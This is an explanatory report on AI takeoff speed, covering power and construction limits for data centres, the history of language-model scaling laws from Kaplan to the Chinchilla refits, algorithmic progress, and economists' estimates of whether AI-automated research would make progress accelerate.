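Ostrovsky thinks the power supply will probably keep up with demand. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually outbid other users for power or build its own supply. Elon Musk's company xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days using gas turbines. By partly shutting down at peak times, data centres could cut their annual consumption by 0.25% and free 76 gigawatts of American grid capacity. But the IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster way to power data centres at scale, because turbines are scarce and reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses.

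Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Companies can still grow steadily by starting early, but the construction time limits how quickly they can respond to a surprise. If AI suddenly became much better at research, the large data centres available over the following two years would mostly be ones already under construction.

Some experiments also take a minimum time, which limits how far the generation time of a feedback loop can fall. Genewein and colleagues note that AI researchers running at superhuman speed would still have to wait for chemical reactions, for factories to make new chips, and for results from living organisms too complex to simulate precisely. Their report lists other frictions, along with developments that might offset them:

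| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | developers run out of good training data | simulations and data that AI systems generate |
| Resources | money, chips or energy grow too slowly | income from AI, greater efficiency, construction |
| Neural networks | the present approach falls short of human ability | new approaches, found partly with AI's help |
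| Harder research | each advance takes more effort | more and better AI researchers |
| Abstraction | systems trained on human ideas cannot form new concepts | learning by interaction, large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | nobody can grade superhuman work quickly and reliably | grading with AI's help |
| Deliberate slowdown | accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to restrictions | commercial pressure and international rivalry |

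Genewein and colleagues leave open which of these would stop progress and which would only delay it. The abstraction problem shows why that is hard to judge. They doubt that a model trained only on writing from before Newton could have worked out general relativity, because it would have lacked calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. Nobody has established that AI has to discover such concepts by testing them against the physical world, but if it does, it may progress no faster than experimental science.

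### Distant limits and near ones

For hardware, there is a strong case that practical limits will matter long before physical ones. Ho and colleagues calculate that CMOS chips running at the central estimate of their efficiency limit, using all the energy the world consumes in a year, could perform about 10^35 operations at 16-bit precision. Recent training runs use about 10^26. Training computation has grown fivefold a year, and at that rate it would grow by the remaining nine orders of magnitude in about 13 years.

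Thermodynamics permits enormous further growth in computing, but if spending keeps rising at today's rate, money would run out before hardware reached that limit. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would grow from $100 million today to about 1% of the world's annual output in seven or eight years. The IEA says data centre investment is already too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, which makes it sensitive to investor sentiment.

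Unlike Landauer's limit, practical ceilings can be raised by building more factories or power stations. They apply mainly to hardware, so a company short of turbines or memory can still run better algorithms on the chips it has. If AI raised the pace of software progress tenfold, from a tripling each year, a thousandfold gain would take about seven and a half months, less than a third of the time needed to build a gigawatt data centre. That would be possible only if finding better algorithms did not require many more chips for experiments.

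## Scaling laws measured in AI training

AI companies can measure how much extra computation improves a model by training many models of different sizes and comparing them. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. AI scaling laws relate the model's prediction error to its number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside it), the number of tokens D in its training text, and the computation C that training uses.

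Researchers usually measure the error as the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of about 14%. The loss can't reach zero, because even a perfect model could not predict with certainty what a writer will say next.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly C ≈ 6ND operations. With a fixed computing budget, a larger model must therefore train on less text. To find the best balance, researchers train models of several sizes on the same budget and plot their losses against model size. Small models lack the capacity to learn everything in the text and large ones are trained on too little of it, so the curve has a lowest point in between. Repeating this with larger budgets shows how the best model size grows with computation.

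### From an exponent of 0.73 to 0.5

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss fell as a power law in whichever resource was scarce, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation. Doubling the parameters therefore lowered the loss by about 5%. The best model size for a given amount of computation, C, grew as C^0.73, leaving data to grow only as C^0.27. Developers responded by building very large models, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives GPT-3 as an example.

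Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They estimated the same exponent by three methods and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and data should grow about equally. With ten times the computation, the best model size is 5.4 times as large under the earlier law and 3.2 times as large under the later one. With a million times the computation, it is 24,000 times as large under the earlier law and 1,000 times as large under the later one.

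Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their law by training a model called Chinchilla. They used the same total computation as for the earlier model Gopher, but gave Chinchilla a quarter as many parameters, 70 billion, and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

They suspected that Kaplan's group had got a different exponent because of its learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the model changes at each step of training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with more than 900 training runs. They started from a close copy of the 2020 set-up and corrected it step by step. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

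| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 experiments | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up at the start of training | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings to each model size, without that schedule | 0.50 |

The replication starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw figure was 0.88, which fell to 0.73 after a correction for the amount of text processed at each step. Most of the errors affected small models more than large ones. Leaving out the last layer understated the computation by about 10% in the largest models but 90% in the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually, was so long that small models needed extra text to get through it. The schedule that Hoffmann's group had blamed made little difference.

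Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' decision not to count the parameters that store the model's vocabulary, which are a large share of a small model and a tiny share of a large one. Pearce and Song trained five very small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary. Porian and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on the full list of causes because they used models up to 200 times larger and varied more settings. Both groups agree that the counting mattered and that the exponent is about 0.5.

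### The 2024 refit

The third method in the 2022 paper fitted one equation to all the training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other two terms are the losses from having too few parameters and too little data. For a given compute budget C, the total loss is lowest when these two terms are in a fixed ratio, so N^α is proportional to D^β. Since ND is proportional to C, the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)).

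This method had given the odd result of 0.46, with a confidence interval of only 0.454 to 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their refit gave 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, which agrees with the other two methods. An interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs.

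The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's scale, the optimal ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter under the faulty fit and 20 under the refit, which is the ratio Chinchilla used.

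### Similarities to the metabolic dispute

The AI dispute resembles the one over whether metabolism scales with an exponent of 2/3 or 3/4. In both, the exponent depended on which sizes researchers studied and how they defined the quantities. Leaving out a model's vocabulary and including cattle that were still digesting both introduced errors that grew or shrank steadily with size, which changed the slope of the fitted line. Researchers in both fields also published rounded numbers that later readers took too literally.

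The main difference from biology is that AI researchers could run the experiment again. They explained the gap between the exponents 0.73 and 0.5 about two years after it appeared, whereas biologists have argued about metabolism for more than a century. Biologists have to compare species such as mice and elephants, which differ in much more than mass. Porian and colleagues could train the same design at 16 sizes and change one setting at a time. Their exponents therefore describe what happens when a developer makes a model larger, not just how existing models differ.

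Experiments are much harder at the largest scale. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, and none at intermediate scales. To predict the effect of a hundred times more computation, forecasters still have to extrapolate, as biologists do with the blue whale.

### Bends, breaks and a false ceiling

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their equations conflicted at large scale. They recommended increasing the amount of data so slowly that the law for computation eventually predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The two predictions crossed at about 9 × 10^23 operations and a trillion parameters, though the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The researchers conjectured that language models of this type would reach their maximum performance there.

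Recent leading models use about 100 times that much computation and are far more capable than any model of 2020, partly because of better algorithms. The predicted ceiling also depended on the exponent that later proved wrong. If data grows as C^0.5 instead of C^0.27, then under the 2020 data law the loss can fall as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the C^−0.050 of the computation law, and the conflict between the two laws nearly disappears. The crossing was therefore weak evidence of a limit, as was the maximum mammal size that biologists calculated from a fitted curve.

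A power law may also change its slope. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula that smoothly joins several power laws, and reports that it extrapolates accurately. With enough segments, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence for it. The formula also can't locate a break beyond the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes extrapolations from such formulas as inherently uncertain.

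*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a simpler version, with a floor and two power laws:

L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

If both terms are positive, the one with the smaller exponent makes up a growing share of their total as computation increases. Suppose the exponents are 0.3 and 0.1 and the terms are equal at some level of computation. The part of the loss above the floor then falls with an exponent of about 0.27 at 10,000 times less computation and about 0.13 at 10,000 times more. A forecaster who extrapolated from only the early part would predict too large a fall in loss.

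Even in the Chinchilla data, the data exponent is not constant. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted each model size separately and found data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. These fits had much smaller errors than the single equation, but many more adjustable numbers. The results changed with the range of data included, as they do for mammals. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

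### Algorithmic progress that depends on scale

A training law holds for one set of methods, and researchers keep improving their methods. In 2024 Anson Ho and others estimated that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Forecasters often treat such gains as a multiplier that applies equally to small and large models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing modern improvements from a small model one at a time. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. If the savings had multiplied, the full set would have made training 21.7 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. The measured gain was only 7.9 times.

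Much larger gains appeared when they compared models at increasing scale. The Transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM, needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. A difference in exponents explains why the advantage grows. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, with q larger than p, then the new design needs computation proportional to C^(p/q) to match an old model trained with computation C. Its advantage therefore grows as C^(1 − p/q). If p/q were 0.75, a hundredfold increase in C would roughly triple the advantage.

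Some of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore come from using old discoveries at larger scale. In the same example, if computation grew by a factor of 4.1 a year and nobody invented anything, efficiency would still appear to rise by 42% a year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold total gain in efficiency by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and the switch to Hoffmann's balance between model size and data, which also matters more at larger scale.

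The experiments support a difference in exponents, but the 88% figure is much less certain. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extends the fitted lines across many orders of magnitude of computation. The estimate also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recommendations before 2022.

If the finding holds, it weakens the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. AI researchers confined to a fixed stock of chips would no longer gain from using existing methods at larger scale. They could still find another design with a better exponent, and its advantage would be greatest at the scale AI companies have already reached. There have been two such changes in a decade, which is too few to estimate how often they happen.

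### Theories of the exponents

A theory that explained the exponents could also show when they should change. One popular explanation starts from Zipf's law, the finding that the k-th most common word in a language has a frequency roughly proportional to k^(−a), with a close to 1. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives a scaling law for AI from this. Zipf's law determines how fast new words appear as a text gets longer. That rate determines how fast new information appears, which determines how much a model gains from more text.

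A simplified version treats text as a series of facts, where the kth most common fact has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), with a above 1. A training set of D statements then probably includes every fact more common than about 1 in D, which is roughly the first D^(1/a) facts. The missing facts make up a share of future text proportional to D^(−(a−1)/a), and the loss above the floor falls at the same rate. If a model is instead limited to storing N facts, its loss above the floor falls as N^(−(a−1)). More data and parameters bring diminishing returns because the remaining facts are increasingly rare.

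Measurements of how quickly texts introduce new information suggest that a is about 1.25, which gives predicted exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Kaplan's exponents are 0.095 and 0.076, but they are not directly comparable because they describe the whole loss, while the theory describes only the part above the floor. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, which includes a floor, gives 0.37 and 0.35, so the predictions are higher than Kaplan's exponents but lower than the refit's. Dębowski doubts that theory alone can explain why the exponents differ so much between studies.

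Barkeshli and colleagues found stronger evidence against Zipf's law as the general explanation. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links and trained small Transformers to predict the steps of a random walk through it. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed a power law as it fell, with exponents of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. Exponential curves fitted these results several times worse.

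The same study shows that the data do influence the exponents. When the models learned from artificial text that preserved only which words follow which, the exponent for parameters was 0.98. It was 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer language model and about 0.50 for real text. Extra parameters helped less when the data were more complex, at least in these small experiments.

Zipf's law can therefore produce a scaling law but is not necessary for one, so the theories do not establish one common mechanism. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more good solutions that training can find, but they have not tested this. Biologists have the same problem with metabolism, where several mechanisms lead to an exponent near 3/4. AI researchers are better placed to solve it because they can create texts with different values of a and check whether the exponents change as predicted.

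### Does a small exponent mean slow progress?

The exponents in Kaplan's laws are very small. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord calculates how much computation is needed to reach a given loss. If the loss falls as C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, the computation needed rises as the 20th power of 1/loss, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much. Ord argues that better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a constant factor but don't change how steeply it rises. On this view, AI has improved quickly mainly because companies have increased their spending so fast.

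The figure of a million depends on leaving out the floor. Pearce and Song report that the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.178), so halving it takes only about 49 times as much computation. According to the 2024 refit, Chinchilla's loss was about 1.97, of which 1.82 was the floor. Using 49 times as much computation would halve the remaining 0.15 or so but lower the total loss by only 4%. Neither figure measures how much more useful the model would be.

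Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. Chinchilla's loss on a collection of Wikipedia articles was about 4% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla made 19% fewer mistakes than Gopher on the MMLU exams. The Wikipedia comparison is rough, because Chinchilla may have seen more of the test text during training. Loss is also an average, so it hides how much difficult steps matter. If a task requires 100 correct steps in a row, a model that fails on 2% of steps will complete it 13% of the time, and one that fails on 1% will complete it 37% of the time.

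Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide qualitative changes in ability, and Ord accepts that practical and financial benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures. Ord makes a strong case that a much lower loss is expensive, because it requires enormous amounts of computation. But the argument is weak as a forecast of slow progress in ability, because loss is a poor measure of what a model can do.

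### Predicting current models

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Hoffmann's law is still the basic model of how data and computation affect the loss. The law covers only pretraining, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Current models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error on tasks. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for this stage are still mostly unpublished.

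One public example is a chart that OpenAI released in 2024 with its reasoning model o1. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for high-school students rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of training computation. This trend can't continue for long, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. One chart from one company also can't show whether other tasks follow the same pattern, especially tasks whose results are hard to check.

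Broader measures of ability show a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues report that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, have risen by a nearly constant amount each time training computation is multiplied by a given factor. But little data is available on the computation used to train models since 2024, so outsiders can't easily check whether the pattern still holds for them. Forecasters can therefore predict the pretraining loss of a somewhat larger model quite well, but they have much less basis to predict what it will be able to do after reinforcement learning.

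### From prediction error to research speed

To forecast takeoff speed, we also need to know how much faster AI research goes when models improve. Suppose research speed were proportional to 1/(L − E)^m, where L − E is the loss above the floor. Since L − E falls as C^(−0.178), research speed would then grow as C^(0.178m). Ten times the computation would make research 1.5 times as fast if m were 1, and almost 8 times as fast if m were 5. If m were above 5.6, research speed would grow faster than computation itself. The exponent 0.178 comes from the training experiments, which give no information about m.

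There may not even be a constant m. A model slightly too unreliable to run experiments alone might add little to research until a small improvement suddenly made it useful. A large improvement could also add little if people or chips became the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues consider the effect of AI ability on research effort to be the hardest part of the feedback loop to measure.

Without that effect, the training laws predict steady improvement at most. If computation kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, the loss above the floor would halve about every two and a half years. Acceleration would have to come from faster growth in computation or from AI systems that find better algorithms.

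## Estimates of how strongly AI speeds up AI research

Economists have measured how much progress extra research brings in fields from farming to microchips, and some now apply the same methods to AI. Their results bear on takeoff speed more directly than any exponent from biology, because they concern the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Most estimates lie close to the value that separates accelerating progress from slowing progress, with wide margins of error on both sides.

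### From research effort to the feedback exponent

Most of these estimates rely on Charles Jones's growth model, in which the efficiency A of AI algorithms grows as

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is research labour, δ is a constant, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β (which Ord writes as φ) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a team of constant size achieves half the percentage growth once algorithms are four times as efficient.

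When AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, L is proportional to A. The feedback exponent is then r = 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

It is hard to measure λ and β separately, but their ratio is easier. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If this rate stays constant while the workforce grows, the rise in L^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β), so

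λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L)

This ratio, the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Some economists call it r. It passes 1 at the same point as the feedback exponent, so it indicates whether progress would accelerate, but unlike the exponent it doesn't indicate how sharply. For example, a return of 1.25 could come from a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.4, which give a feedback exponent of 1.1, or from a λ of 0.05 and a β of 0.04, which give an exponent of 1.01. A tenfold rise in A would raise the growth rate by 26% in the first case and by 2% in the second.

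### Measured returns to research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms, and found research productivity falling everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. Sustaining it takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that semiconductor research productivity was falling by about 6.8% a year.

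The return to research was high in this example, although sceptics often cite it against an intelligence explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, a return of roughly 5. Bloom and colleagues showed that a constant number of researchers could not have sustained Moore's law, but a workforce that grew in proportion to chip density would have been far more than enough. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also puts the historical return for computing hardware at about 5, though it predicts a lower return for intellectual work alone and as chips approach physical limits.

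A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips are now about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so each doubling by today's larger workforce adds far more density than a doubling did then. Steady exponential growth is a demanding standard, and research can fall short of it without becoming unproductive.

For software the returns are lower. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites one review of many studies that found a fairly strong penalty for duplicated effort, and another that found only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows. If λ and β are both small, their ratio could be above or below 1. Erdil and colleagues estimated a return of 0.83 for computer chess. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) estimated a range of 1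 to 4 by comparing how quickly efficiency had doubled in several areas of AI with the growth in research input. Tadepalli lists these figures alongside two other studies from 2025, one by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

| Estimate | Field | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
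| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of AI | – | 1–4 |

Ten times the research effort makes software about 7 times as efficient if the return is 0.83, and 78 times as efficient if it is 1.89. Most of the ranges include 1, so the data don't show whether software progress would accelerate by itself.

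Small choices of method can move an estimated return from above 1 to below it. Tadepalli gets a return of 1.07 by dividing an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year by a research input growth rate of 0.86. Both are logarithmic rates, equivalent to multiplying efficiency by 2.5 and laboratory staff, the measure of research input, by 2.4 each year. The efficiency rate draws mainly on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of better hardware. If research input had instead tripled each year, as other economists assume when they include computing power, the return would be 0.84. The two rates also cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the price data run only from April 2024 to November 2025.

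### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

Jones's model treats many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli considers this implausible because no number of first-year students could replace a leading AI researcher, and therefore separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI systems do per unit of computing power on tasks they can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks they can perform.

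Both the cost of running AI and the range of tasks it can do have to improve quickly. If AI only became cheaper to run, the tasks that still needed people would limit research output. If people must do a share h of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour could multiply research output by at most (1/h)^2.56, under Tadepalli's assumption about how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. That limit is about 6 if people do half the tasks and about 370 if they do a tenth. If AI learned new tasks without becoming cheaper to run, a fixed stock of chips would have to cover more and more work.

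Tadepalli estimates how fast capability grows from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and assumes that the lengths of long research tasks follow a power law. Under that assumption, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. The resulting estimates of the return are 3.45 for capability, which is far above the threshold, and 1.07 for efficiency. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations.

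The capability figure is uncertain because it extends a curve fitted to 96 software and research tasks to all of AI research. The longest projects, such as choosing a research direction over several years, may not fit that curve. The finding that the outcome depends on efficiency is more useful. Knowing how fast efficiency actually grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs in the model, and current estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

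### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful a better model has to be for the acceleration of AI research to become self-sustaining. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three terms is above 1.

| Term | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
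| Percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort | 1 | efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year |
| Proportional gain in research effort from one more index point | 0.09 | a reported fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points |
| Index points gained for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of efficiency | 6.5 | index scores of models trained with different amounts of computation |

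The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. For the product to reach 1 with the other two terms unchanged, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5) instead of the estimated 9%.

A product of 0.6 still implies a substantial effect. Suppose a company increases its research effort by 1%. Its algorithms become 1% more efficient, its next model scores 0.065 points higher, and that model adds another 0.6% to research effort. The next round adds about 0.3%, and the total increase, including the original 1%, comes to about 2.4%. The feedback more than doubles the original increase, but growth fades unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

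The middle term has the weakest support. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues call this very likely an overestimate. They also assume that AI gave no benefit in February 2025, at the start of the 16-point range. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would lower the middle term to about 4% and the product to about 0.3. The engineers would have had to become about 12 times as productive for the product to reach the threshold.

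However, an average over 16 points may understate the gain from the latest point. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the last four points would each have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

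Their figure of 1 for the first term assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold annual growth. With that estimate and the same research input, the first term would be 2.1 and the product about 1.2. However, research input may now be growing faster than they assume, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

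Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle term without relying on engineers' own reports of their productivity. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the term equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates of that number from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would not be enough. No company publishes this share, so outsiders cannot yet make the calculation.

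### Evidence from inside AI companies

Between August and October 2026, METR studied the pace of research inside Anthropic using internal data, scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause. AI still mainly assisted researchers and could not by itself make major contributions to the most important parts of training.

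This is better evidence than a survey of engineers because it measures the result, not just how busy or productive people feel. It shows that the feedback is already large, but AI companies were also adding staff and chips, so it doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself.

Other measures are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Anthropic's developers merge eight times as much code per quarter as they used to, according to Live in the Future, yet the pace of progress has only about doubled. Some of the extra code may be less important, and the company still has to run experiments and train models. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

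Researchers cannot tell from benchmark scores alone why the scores rose. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, speeding up in April 2024. That was ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, so AI agents are unlikely to have caused the speedup. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

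### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

AI research needs computing power to run experiments and people or AI systems to plan them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, better planning can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress. For example, if σ were 0.5 and both inputs began with equal weight, an unlimited supply of AI researchers with no extra computing power could at most double the effective research effort.

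Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies for a software explosion with a fixed stock of chips:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is larger than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the weight of labour in research must be larger than β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as research advances.

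Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible because it would also let a constant number of human researchers set off an explosion. The value of σ therefore matters as much as the return to research.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, from the history of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so a large increase in computing power per employee would suggest that companies could substitute one for the other. This analysis gave a σ of 2.58. But AI models also grew, so an experiment near the size of the leading models needed more and more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.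 A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are not enough to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio would not distort the estimates, but a change over time could distort both. The second estimate is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first estimate is not robust either, as it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

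How far computing power limits research depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing power. AI systems that learned more than people do from small tests would loosen this bottleneck without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure σ directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

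AI could also help supply the missing chips. Forethought estimates a chance of about 50% that software progress alone would accelerate once AI does all the research. Adding AI-designed chips raises this to about 75%, and also adding factories built and run by AI and robots raises it to about 90%. These are rough judgements, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The chip and factory loops are also slower than the software loop. Training a new model takes about three months, producing a stock of redesigned chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years. If acceleration had to wait for chips, takeoff would be much more gradual at first.

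### Acceleration in narrow abilities

AI systems might become very good at improving algorithms without improving as fast at other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think this form of acceleration is more likely in the near future, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster but can't quickly check whether a business plan or a new theory is good. Mathematics and software could then advance rapidly while work that is harder to test continued at about its old pace. A forecast of takeoff speed based on coding tests would then be wrong about most of the economy.

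Conversely, an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI agents. The agent's method of improvement may stay the same throughout.

Even within AI research, rapid progress in one area can end once the parts that AI cannot improve make up most of the cost. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no amount of research can more than double its speed on that chip.

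The benefit of better algorithms may also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't help until the company trains with more computation. Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a sharp limit, but a milder one would weaken the loop over time, even if the loop were above the threshold today.

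### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion must show that growth would stay fast while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude. A brief period of acceleration is not enough. For example, a 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to infinity in 2026.

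Thorstad disputes the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 argument that more intelligent designers would produce proportionally more intelligent machines. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of the field, before researchers had made the easy discoveries. Turing may also have had an unusual talent for designing machines rather than greater general intelligence. Thorstad is right that the example cannot support a law covering many generations of AI. The same objection applies to the measured returns to research, which cover a few years of human-led progress.

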